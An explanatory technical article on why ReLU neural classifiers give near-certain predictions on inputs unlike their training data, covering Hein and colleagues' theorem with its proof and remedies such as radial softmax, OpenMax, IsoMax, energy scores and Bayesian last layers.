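# Reducing neural classifiers' confidence on unfamiliar inputs: training, hidden activations, architecture and the output layer

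## Why a classifier can be certain about an input unlike its training data

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes by giving each class a probability. Engineers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, until the correct classes receive high probabilities. It usually works well on new inputs of the same kind. On other kinds of input, it often gives one class most of the probability, sometimes more than 99%, even though none of the classes fits. This matters in medical diagnosis and driving, where a system can refer an uncertain answer to a doctor or check it against a second sensor but probably won't do so for a confident one.

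Researchers broadly agree that neural classifiers can be too confident on unfamiliar inputs, but they disagree about whether to fix this in the output layer, the training procedure, the hidden layers' activation functions, or the overall architecture. Much of the disagreement goes back to a theorem about one very common family of networks, and its proof is short enough to follow in full.

### From class scores to confidence

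Someone could give a grey picture of a horse to a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. The pixel values pass through several layers of units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a hidden activation function, usually ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The activations of the last hidden layer form a vector called the feature. The output layer uses the feature to compute ten unbounded numbers, one for each digit, called class scores or logits.

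The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on input $x$, and $K$ for the number of classes. Then

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the ten probabilities add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose the horse gets a score of 6 for the digit 7 and 0 for each of the other nine digits. The softmax then gives the 7 a probability of 97.8%, and this largest probability is the classifier's confidence. With ten classes, confidence can't fall below 10%, its value when all ten scores are equal, which is the answer one would want for a horse. There is no "none of these" class, so any probability one digit loses goes to the others.

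Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) ran this test in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They showed a digit classifier greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, which are small photographs of vehicles and animals, including horses. The classifier's average confidence was 49.2% on these photographs, compared with 99.1% on real digits, but its confidence on individual photographs reached 99.60%.

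A picture of a horse is an out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, input for this classifier because it comes from a different source or category than the training data. A new handwritten digit is an in-distribution, or familiar, input. The horse is far OOD because it looks nothing like a digit. Handwritten letters are near OOD and harder to distinguish from digits. The same network's average confidence on a dataset of letters was 82.1%. Hein and colleagues point out that some of this confidence is reasonable, because a handwritten "o" or "i" may look exactly like a 0 or a 1, and no classifier could be expected to give every digit equal probability for such an image.

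Several related fields study the same problem under other names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish them mainly by what the training data contain. In open-set recognition, a network is trained on some of the classes in a dataset and tested on all of them, and it must label inputs from the classes it knows and flag the rest. Novelty detection is the extreme case, with a single known class. Anomaly detection allows for abnormal examples accidentally included in the training set. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the network still has to distinguish many classes, as an ordinary classifier does, and the unfamiliar test inputs typically come from another dataset.

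### Measuring the fault

Three metrics are common in this literature. They measure different things, so a method can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

Mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a dataset. On unfamiliar inputs, lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, where the score is usually the confidence. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs tend to score higher. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the classifier accepts when its score threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. A lower FPR@95 is better.

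AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on the order of the scores, while MMC depends on their size. Four made-up confidences illustrate the difference.

| Input | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar A | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar A | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Familiar B | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Unfamiliar B | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The change lowers the MMC on the two unfamiliar inputs from 0.775 to 0.40, a large apparent improvement, but the AUROC stays at 0.75. AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar input, in which the familiar input gets the higher confidence. Familiar A gets higher confidence than both unfamiliar inputs, and familiar B gets higher confidence than only one, which makes three pairs out of four. The change doesn't alter the order of the four inputs, so the AUROC doesn't change either. The classifier is now less confident about everything, including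 digits, but no better at telling digits from horses. Both before and after the change, a threshold that accepts both familiar inputs also accepts unfamiliar A.

In practice, a classifier can also be too confident on unfamiliar inputs and still separate them well from familiar ones. The digit classifier's average confidence on grey photographs was 49.2%, nearly five times the ideal 10%. Yet its AUROC was 0.996, and a threshold that accepted 95% of real digits accepted only 0.3% of the photographs (the FPR@95), because its confidence on digits was higher still. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was much worse at separating pictures of house numbers from familiar pictures. Its average confidence on the house numbers was 80.0%, with an AUROC of 0.850 and an FPR@95 of 78.3%.

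### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

The theorem concerns what happens when an input moves away from the origin, the point where every input value is zero, along a straight line. Multiply the input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ and watch the confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network, under one weak condition, and for almost any starting input $x$, there is a class $k$ with

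$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x)=1.$$

For any confidence level below 100%, some multiple of $x$ reaches it. This result, Theorem 3.1 in their paper, covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling. It also covers leaky ReLU, which has a small slope where ReLU is flat.

The proof begins with the shape of the function that such a network computes. A single ReLU unit is either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes its weighted sum through unchanged. A unit that computes ReLU$(2x-4)$, for instance, is zero up to $x=2$ and equals $2x-4$ beyond. Now fix the on/off state of every hidden unit in the network. Nothing is left but weighted sums of weighted sums, and these collapse into one affine map, that is, a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

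$$f(x)=Vx+a.$$

For each class, the matrix $V$ has a row $v_k$ and the vector $a$ has an offset $a_k$. Each on/off pattern has its own $V$ and $a$. $N$ hidden units have at most $2^N$ patterns, so the input space divides into a finite number of linear regions, with a single affine map on each. Every region is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Regions are convex because each hidden unit cuts the space with a flat boundary, and a region consists of the points that lie on the same side of each cut as one another.

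Beyond some distance, the ray from the origin through $x$ stays in a single region. Each region is convex, so if two points on the ray lie in the same region, the segment between them does too. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it later, and since there are finitely many regions, it can change regions only finitely many times.

In that last region the score of class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is a straight line in $\alpha$. Let $k$ be the class whose line has the steepest upward slope. Its lead over any other class $l$ is

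$$f_k(\alpha x)-f_l(\alpha x)=\alpha\langle v_k-v_l,x\rangle+(a_k-a_l).$$

The offsets stay the same while the first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so class $k$ eventually leads every other class by margins that grow without limit.

It remains to put the leads into the softmax. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $e^{f_k}$ gives

$$p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{-\left(f_k(\alpha x)-f_l(\alpha x)\right)}}.$$

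Every lead in the exponents tends to infinity, so every term of the sum tends to zero and the fraction tends to 1, which completes the proof.

The weak condition is needed because the argument assumed that one class has the steepest line. If two rows of $V$ were identical, the scores of two classes could rise together forever, and the softmax would settle at a split between them that depends on their offsets. Hein and colleagues therefore require that no region's matrix contain two identical rows. Exact ties can then happen only along exceptional directions, which together fill no volume, which is why the statement includes the words "almost any". They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates the condition, unless its output is constant. They add that a violation would exempt only the inputs in that region from the result, and that nobody knows how to enforce one during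 training.

This argument does not depend on the training data. The data determine which class wins in each direction, but the certainty arises because the class scores keep changing linearly however far the input moves, and softmax converts a large lead in score into a probability close to 1.

### A two-class example, and what temperature does to it

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and along some ray the gap between their scores is half the distance from the origin. With two classes, the softmax confidence in the higher-scoring class is $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$. The confidence is 73% at distance 2, where the gap is 1, and 99.3% at distance 10, where the gap is 5.

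Temperature scaling, a popular remedy for overconfidence, divides all class scores by a fixed number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T=10$, the gap becomes a twentieth of the distance.

| Distance from the origin | Confidence, no temperature | Confidence, temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 62.2% |
| 20 | above 99.9% | 73.1% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 99.3% |

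The same confidence values appear in both columns, but at different distances. The 73.1% moves from distance 2 to 20, and the 99.3% from 10 to 100. Any other fixed temperature would rescale these distances by a different factor. Confidence still ranks the inputs along the ray in the same order, so no threshold can separate near inputs from far ones any better than before. If the training data lie at around distance 4, the classifier's confidence on the inputs it was trained on also falls from 88% to 55%.

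Hein and colleagues concluded from this that adjusting the softmax output afterwards, by changing the temperature or rejecting doubtful inputs, cannot catch the far-away cases, and that only a change of architecture can solve the problem. The proof fully supports the first claim for any rule that depends on the size of the softmax confidence, but it is less clear that it supports the second. A very distant input produces enormous class scores, so the network still contains information that the input is unusual. The softmax discards that information by mapping the scores to the same 100% that an easy, familiar input gets. A different last step, applied to the same scores or the same feature, might use it. Later researchers disagree mainly about whether such a step can do as well as deeper changes.

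### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every ray leaves the range of valid images, perhaps long before it reaches the network's last region. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and measured how much the limit on pixel values protects a classifier. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by a factor $\alpha$ and looked for the smallest $\alpha$ at which an ordinarily trained network became 99.9% confident. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). Most of the enlarged inputs were no longer valid images. When the researchers brought them back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending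 on the dataset.

In a more direct search, the researchers used an optimiser to change each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. The average confidence rose to 100% on all four datasets, and the AUROC fell to between 0.000 and 0.035, which means that nearly every one of these meaningless images received higher confidence than nearly every real one. The box therefore gives little protection against inputs optimised for high confidence.

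The theorem neither implies the 80.0% figure for the house numbers nor rules out a much lower one. The house numbers are ordinary photographs that nobody scaled or searched for, and their pixel values are in the same range as those of the training pictures. The theorem therefore can't be assumed to explain every confident error on an image benchmark, especially errors on near OOD inputs, which by definition are not far from the training data.

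Its scope is also limited by activation function, which matters more now that many networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn that the result does not automatically extend to smooth activations. They fitted small GELU networks to the curve $x^2$ on the interval from −3 to 3 and followed the output outside it. In 14 of 15 networks, the output grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other, but these networks had units pointing in both directions. This is evidence of straight-line growth in GELU networks, but it comes from networks that take one input and predict a number, and it does not prove the same for classifiers.

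Classifiers can also become less certain as inputs become less familiar. Rocha and colleagues discuss a finding by Kang and colleagues, who tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with shifted inputs. As the high-dimensional inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to drift towards the constant prediction that would have given the lowest training loss if the network could not see its input. For a classifier with equally common classes and the usual training loss, that constant gives every class the same probability, which is the desired output for an unfamiliar input such as a horse. Rocha and colleagues give two reasons why both results can hold. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which keep the activations bounded and so prevent the unlimited linear growth that the proof requires. In high dimensions, an unfamiliar input also often produces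 weak features, so the output depends mainly on the output layer's constant terms. A ReLU classifier is therefore bound to be certain about some inputs far from its training data, but a given unfamiliar photograph may well not be one of them.

### Ensembles, dropout and other measures of uncertainty

A single network's confidence is a crude signal of uncertainty. Disagreement among several predictions for the same input can also serve as a warning, and two methods produce such predictions. In an ensemble, engineers train several networks separately and average their probabilities. In Monte Carlo dropout, they run one network several times with randomly chosen units switched off.

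Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the analysis to such sets in *Know Your Limits* and proved a result for four measures. One is the maximum softmax probability, described above. Class variance is how much the members' probabilities for each class vary, averaged over the classes. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the members' averaged prediction spreads probability over the classes, and is largest when every class has the same probability. Approximate mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, so it is high when each member is confident but they disagree.

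Unlike Hein and colleagues, they let only one input value grow and hold the others fixed, as when a single entry in a patient's record becomes extreme. The path again ends in one linear region for each network in the set. There each member's scores change linearly with the growing value, so its probabilities approach fixed values, as do the average of the members' probabilities and all four measures computed from them. Formally, this requires that the matrix $V$ of each member's last region have no zero entry. This excludes, for example, a path that runs alongside a decision boundary, the line where two classes are equally probable, since a small sideways step there would still change the answer.

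A network's output can settle at a fixed value without being confident. For a single network to become certain of one class, Ulmer and Cinà also require that the column of $V$ for the growing input value have no repeated entries. If both members of a two-network ensemble become certain of the same class far out, the ensemble is certain too. If they become certain of different classes, the averaged prediction stays at 50% for each of those classes, and the entropy stays well above zero, or at its maximum in a two-class problem. Which of these happens depends on the members' outer regions, and moving the input still further out does not raise the entropy. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, although a diverse enough ensemble may detect them in many directions.

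Their plots show this for two interleaved crescents of points, with 500 training examples. A single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large, open-ended areas of constant certainty beyond the data. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, had fewer such areas. They left open whether the results extend to the GELU activation function.

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated points in the plane from two overlapping classes, most of them within a distance of about 30 from the centre, and then tested six methods at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability. For the ReLU ensembles and for dropout, it was approximately zero in both ranges, however much training data the networks had received. Gaussian processes, a statistical method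 whose predictions fall back towards a neutral starting assumption where data are missing, gave higher uncertainty there. On one of the datasets, the networks' probabilities in the thin outer part of the test data matched the true class frequencies almost perfectly. Confident extrapolation is therefore sometimes correct, but the networks' low uncertainty did not reflect that they had hardly any data to support it. Grefsrud and colleagues ask readers not to generalise beyond the three small datasets they used.

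A Bayesian network helps somewhat more because it uses a distribution of plausible weights instead of a single fixed set. Far from the data, the average score gap still grows in proportion to distance, but the spread of the gap across plausible weights grows just as fast. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), confidence in a two-class problem therefore tends to a constant strictly below 100%, though not necessarily near 50%.

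### Where a repair can go

An engineer can change each premise of Hein and colleagues' proof. The last premise is that the network ends in a softmax over a closed list of classes. Changing only this output layer leaves the layers that compute the feature intact. For example, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class designed to dominate the original ones as the input to a ReLU network moves far from the training data.

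Changing the training procedure can also reduce confidence on unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) formulates the common approach as adding a penalty for high confidence on outliers, which are examples that stand in for unfamiliar inputs. Other researchers alter the training loss without using outliers. A ReLU network is still piecewise linear after either kind of training. Even after adversarial confidence enhanced training, a method of this type from Hein and colleagues, scaling the input far enough still produced 99.9% confidence. Training can, however, change the network's behaviour at the distances where real inputs lie.

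The straight lines come from the hidden activation functions, which can be replaced with functions that approach zero away from the data. Radial basis networks do this, and their predicted class probabilities provably become almost uniform far from the data. Another option is to constrain the layers so that inputs far apart stay far apart in feature space, which lets the output layer use that distance. The remaining option is to keep the classifier unchanged and add a second model to detect unfamiliar inputs. This can be a density model, which estimates how likely an input is under the training data, or a network trained to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) uses such a network, and the combined classifier provably loses confidence as the input moves away from the training data.

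## The case for changing only the output layer

A ReLU network's class scores keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, and the softmax turns the growing gaps between them into near-certainty. Some researchers leave this growth alone and change what happens to the scores afterwards. This lets engineers keep their usual training procedure and the hidden layers, which produce the features that make the classifier accurate. They don't need a second model, and often don't need outlier data. Some of these methods replace the output function and train the network in the ordinary way, while others work on an already trained network.

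A different output layer could also, in principle, recognise inputs far from the training data by using the size of the class scores, which the softmax discards.

### Radial softmax

Vagel (2020), in *Radial Softmax*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, replaced the softmax with a function of a similar form. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$. Its probability is

$$s_i=\frac{e^{c_i-|z_i|}+e^{b_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(e^{c_j-|z_j|}+e^{b_j}\right)}.$$

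Radial softmax gives a class more probability as its score approaches zero from either side, whereas the ordinary softmax gives it more as its score rises. The term $e^{c_i-|z_i|}$ is largest when the score is zero and shrinks exponentially as the score moves away. The term $e^{b_i}$ does not depend on the input, so it is the weight left for class $i$ when its score is far from zero. By default, the network learns $b_i$ and $c_i$ along with its other parameters.

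Suppose a digit classifier has $e^{b_i}=0.1$ and $e^{c_i}=89$ for all ten digits. A clear handwritten 7 might get a score of 0 for 7 and 20 for the other digits. The 7 then has a weight of 89.1 and each other digit has a weight of 0.1, so the confidence is 99%. If a picture of a horse gets scores of 20 or −20 for every digit, all the weights are 0.1 and each digit gets a probability of 10%.

Vagel set four requirements for the function and proved that it meets them:

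- The outputs are probabilities that add up to one.
- Each class's probability peaks when its score is zero and falls symmetrically on both sides.
- When all scores are far from zero, the outputs approach a chosen set of class proportions $\pi_i$, such as the share of each class in the training data. Setting $b_i=\ln\pi_i$ achieves this.
- The designer can choose the highest probability $M_i$ that class $i$ can reach, anywhere between $\pi_i$ and 1. This takes $c_i=\ln\frac{M_i-\pi_i}{1-M_i}$.

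The digit example uses $\pi_i=0.1$ and $M_i=0.99$, which is where the 89 comes from.

Vagel first tested the function on points in the plane, where a map can show the confidence everywhere. The two-moons dataset has 2,000 training points in two interleaved crescents, one for each class. The eight-moons dataset arranges four such pairs in a grid, with 8,000 training points and a separate class for each crescent. On each dataset, Vagel trained one network with the softmax and one with radial softmax. Each network had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. All four classified every test point correctly, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the differences in confidence.

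On the two moons dataset, the softmax network was almost 100% confident nearly everywhere outside a thin strip where the classes meet. The radial softmax network was about 90% confident around the moons, and its confidence fell gradually farther out, reaching 50% in some areas. On eight moons, Vagel examined the class probabilities along a horizontal line running outwards from the centre of the data. Once the line left the data, radial softmax gave every class a probability of about 12%, close to the ideal 12.5%, while softmax soon gave one class nearly 100%. However, on a square drawn around the eight moons, radial softmax's confidence still rose to nearly 100% in places, including around one corner.

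### Why radial softmax escapes the theorem

Vagel proved that the outputs approach the chosen proportions if every score is far from zero, but did not prove that unfamiliar inputs have such scores. The following argument, which is not in the thesis, supplies that step by combining Vagel's formula with Hein and colleagues' description of a ReLU network.

In the last linear region that a ray enters, the score of class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$. Its size grows without limit unless $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ is exactly zero. If $v_k$ is not a row of zeros, this happens only when $x$ is at right angles to $v_k$, and the inputs for which that is true form a flat slice with no volume. There are finitely many regions and classes, so all the slices together still have no volume. For almost every $x$, then, all the scores move away from zero, whether upwards or downwards,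 and every term $e^{c_k-|z_k|}$ vanishes. What remains is

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}s_i(\alpha x)=\frac{e^{b_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{b_j}}.$$

If all the $b_j$ are equal, the confidence far away is $1/K$, the lowest possible value. The argument holds only if no region's affine map has a row of zeros, because a class with such a row would have a constant score throughout the region and could keep a high probability there.

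This limit applies to each ray separately, so confident errors can still occur at any distance. Where a class's score crosses zero in an outer region, the points with scores near zero form a strip around the crossing. The strip can extend outwards forever at the same width, and inside it the class's probability can be close to its maximum. The limit holds because almost every ray from the origin eventually leaves the strip, but at every distance some inputs are still inside it. Such a strip could explain the confident areas around the eight moons, although Vagel did not investigate their cause.

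### When the network learns the wrong fallback

In another experiment, Vagel kept the eight crescents but divided them between just two classes. Radial softmax again reached 100% test accuracy, but this time it barely reduced confidence away from the data. Over about three-quarters of the surrounding area, confidence fell only to around 95%, and elsewhere it fell even less.

The learned values of $b$ explain the result. The last column below applies the limit derived above to the values that Vagel reports.

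| Dataset | $b$ for class 1 | $b$ for class 2 | Class 2's probability far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | −2.091 | −1.880 | 55% |
| Eight moons, two classes | −4.957 | −0.414 | 99% |

The probability in the second row is $1/(1+e^{-4.957+0.414})=0.989$. The two classes were equally common, so the right answer far away was 50%. Vagel picked two points to show how little the scores mattered, one with scores of 30 and 60 and the other with scores of 70 and 50. All four scores are so far from zero that the terms containing $c$ are negligible, so $b$ alone makes class 2 more probable at both points.

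Vagel left the cause to later research. A likely reason is that nothing in the training loss ties $b$ to the class proportions, since the loss depends only on the training points and none of those are far away. With the reported $b$ and $c$, class 1 gets 99.5% when its own score is zero and the other score is far from zero, and class 2 gets 98.9% when both scores are far from zero. The network can therefore fit the training data easily by bringing class 1's score close to zero on the class 1 crescents and treating everything else, including unfamiliar inputs, as class 2.

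To repair this, Vagel fixed the parameters before training, with $b=0.01$ and $c=1$ for both classes. This makes the predicted probability 50% for far-away inputs by construction. The network needed 1,200 passes through the data instead of 800 to reach 100% test accuracy, and its probabilities stayed between about 20% and 80%. The upper limit matches the formula, which gives a maximum of $(e^{1}+e^{0.01})/(e^{1}+2e^{0.01})=0.787$.

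The ceiling applies to familiar points too. On the square around the data, most points still did not get a balanced answer. Much of the improvement therefore came from lowering all confidences, which reduces the mean maximum confidence (MMC) but does not by itself help separate familiar from unfamiliar points. A larger $c$ would raise the ceiling, for example to 99% with $b=\ln 0.5$ and $c=\ln 49$.

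Vagel suggests searching over a grid of fixed parameter values when a network learns bad ones. The engineer would need some unfamiliar inputs to choose between the candidates, because even the network with the bad values had 100% test accuracy. On image datasets, where Vagel let the networks learn the parameters, the gains were small and mixed.

### Earlier replacements for the softmax

At least four improvements to the softmax were proposed for this problem before radial softmax. Vagel's thesis cites none of them and states, based on a literature review, that radial softmax is the first.

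The oldest of these methods is OpenMax, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) presented as an alternative to the softmax for the final layer. For each class, the engineer takes a trained network's score vectors for the training examples it classified correctly and averages them. The engineer then measures how far each vector lies from that average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve converts a new input's distance from the class average into an estimated probability that the input is an outlier for that class.

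OpenMax uses these probabilities to reduce the scores of the highest-ranked classes, and adds the amount removed to the score of an extra "unknown" class. If the top class has a score of 10 and loses 60% of it, its score falls to 4 and the unknown class gains 6. A softmax over all the scores, including the unknown class's, then gives the final probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if the unknown class is the most probable or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

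The method compares the whole vector of scores because the scores of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks, whales and large fish. Researchers can construct a "fooling image", a meaningless picture that a network classifies with near-certainty, but the image raises the score of one class without producing the matching pattern in the other scores.

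Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network with 1,000 classes, using 50,000 familiar photographs, 15,000 from categories outside the training set and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold. It was much less useful for near OOD inputs, as Bendale and Boult found it unlikely to reject an unknown class that was only a fine-grained variant of a known one. Any method that uses only the scores has this limitation, since two images with the same scores must get the same answer. In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) later removed the class averages and distances by modelling the scores directly, and reported better results than OpenMax.

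One-versus-rest outputs also predate the thesis. They replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, $1/(1+e^{-f_k(x)})$, so the probabilities no longer have to add up to one. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) describes one such model, the Deep Open Classifier of Shu and colleagues. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) explains that an engineer can give each class its own threshold and reject an input that passes none of them.

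Suppose a digit classifier gives an image of a horse a score of −2 for the digit 7 and −8 for every other digit. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it gives the 7 a probability of 97.8%, while a sigmoid applied to the 7's score alone gives 11.9%. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) also reports lower confidence on unknown inputs with sigmoids than with the softmax.

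Sigmoids can still give high confidence far from the training data, because if any class's score rises without limit along a ray, its sigmoid tends to 1. They give low probabilities for every class only where all the scores fall. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) instead computes each class's probability from the distance between the feature and a learned class centre. A distance of zero gives a probability of exactly 1, and a feature far from every centre can get a low probability for every class.

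The predecessor closest in form to radial softmax is Inhibited Softmax. Możejko, Susik and Karczewski (2018), in *Inhibited Softmax for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, added a constant to the denominator:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j}+e^{a}}.$$

The probability not assigned to the known classes, $e^a$ divided by the denominator, measures the uncertainty. If all ten scores are zero and $a=1$, it is about 21%. In an ordinary ReLU network, however, a single large score would make $e^a$ negligible. Możejko and colleagues therefore changed the activation function of the last hidden layer to $1/(1+x^2)$, which approaches zero for large inputs, and removed the output layer's constant terms. They also added a term to the training loss that rewards large activations on the training data.

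With these changes, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers rose from 0.866 to 0.931, while accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. Możejko and colleagues report that the additional changes significantly improved the uncertainty estimates, so the result only weakly supports changing the output layer alone.

IsoMax, the last of the four, does leave the hidden layers as they are. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) gives each class a learned point in feature space, called a prototype. The class score is minus the distance from the feature to the prototype, multiplied by 10 during training but not for prediction. If the distances to two prototypes are 1 and 1.5, the gap between the scores is 5 in training, which gives a confidence of 99.3% and a low loss. At prediction, the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 62.2%. The warning signal is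 the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread.

For a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, switching from softmax confidence to IsoMax and entropy cut the share of house numbers accepted at the 95% threshold (FPR@95) from 67.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.4% to 95.2%. On the harder CIFAR-100, FPR@95 for house numbers fell only from 79.4% to 76.6%, even though the AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.886.

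IsoMax's geometry also rules out the certainty that Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts for ordinary ReLU classifiers. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any feature to two prototypes can differ by at most the distance between the prototypes. This limits the gap between two class scores, however far away the input is, so the confidence can't approach 100%. It need not fall to $1/K$ either, because the gap usually settles at some value other than zero. Macêdo and Ludermir (2021), in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, later modified the distances and replaced entropy with the smallest distance to any prototype. They report significantly better detection. Another advantage of the smallest distance is that it keeps growing as the feature moves away.

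Vagel's claim to be first is therefore wrong as stated. A narrower claim may hold, because none of these four methods combines a probability that peaks at a score of zero with a fallback to learned class proportions.

### Reading the scores of a trained network differently

Engineers can also keep the output function unchanged and compute a separate warning score from it. ODIN, a method by Liang and colleagues, divides the class scores by a temperature and slightly changes the input in the direction that raises the network's confidence. It then uses the resulting softmax confidence as the score. The method works if this raises confidence more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. It requires no retraining, but Macêdo and colleagues point out that Liang and colleagues used OOD examples to choose its settings.

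The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed, uses the denominator of the softmax. At a temperature of 1 it is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)}.$$

A low energy counts as a sign of a familiar input. Adding 100 to every class score leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the energy by 100, so the energy reflects the overall size of the class scores, which softmax confidence ignores. But if the highest class score rises without limit along a ray, the energy falls without limit, and the input looks more familiar the farther out it is. The energy score may still work well on ordinary photographs, but it does not protect against the inputs that the theorem describes.

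### Uncertainty about the last layer's weights

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) keeps the trained hidden layers fixed and changes how the last layer makes its prediction. Many slightly different last-layer weights would fit the training data about as well as the trained ones, and the paper averages the predictions made with these alternatives.

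They use a Laplace approximation to describe the plausible weights by a Gaussian distribution. Its mean $\mu$ is the trained weight vector. Its covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the weights may vary, is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\mu$. The variance is small where the loss rises steeply, because even a small change in the weights would make the fit much worse, and large where the loss is nearly flat.

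For two classes, a single score is enough. With $\phi$ for the feature, the score has mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. Averaging the sigmoid $\sigma$ over this distribution gives approximately

$$p(y=1\mid x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14159. The numerator is the ordinary score, and the denominator shrinks it according to the uncertainty. Since the denominator is always positive, the sign of the score never changes, so the decision boundary and the accuracy stay the same.

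Far out along a ray, the variance grows with the square of the distance, so its square root keeps pace with the score in the numerator and the fraction settles at a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the confidence far away is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain.

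Where the confidence settles depends on how uncertain the score is. If the standard deviation of the score is as large as its mean, the confidence settles at 83.1%. If it is a tenth of the mean, the confidence settles above 99.99%, which is hardly better than an ordinary network. An engineer can lower this limit by assuming a larger prior variance (a wider spread of possible weights before training), but this also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance by rewarding accurate predictions on held-out familiar data and low confidence on random noise images, so their method does use artificial outliers to set this one number.

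In a two-class digit test, the ordinary network had an average confidence of 100.0% on noise images multiplied by 100, with an AUROC of 0.002. The Bayesian last layer reduced that confidence to 67.5% and raised the AUROC to 0.996, but it also lowered the average confidence on real digits from 99.9% to 79.4%.

The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes varied. With ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for a CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for the MNIST network, with an AUROC of 0.096. Treating the weights of all layers as uncertain takes more computation, but it lowered the MNIST network's average confidence to 55.6%, with an AUROC of 0.973, so changing only the last layer was not enough on that dataset.

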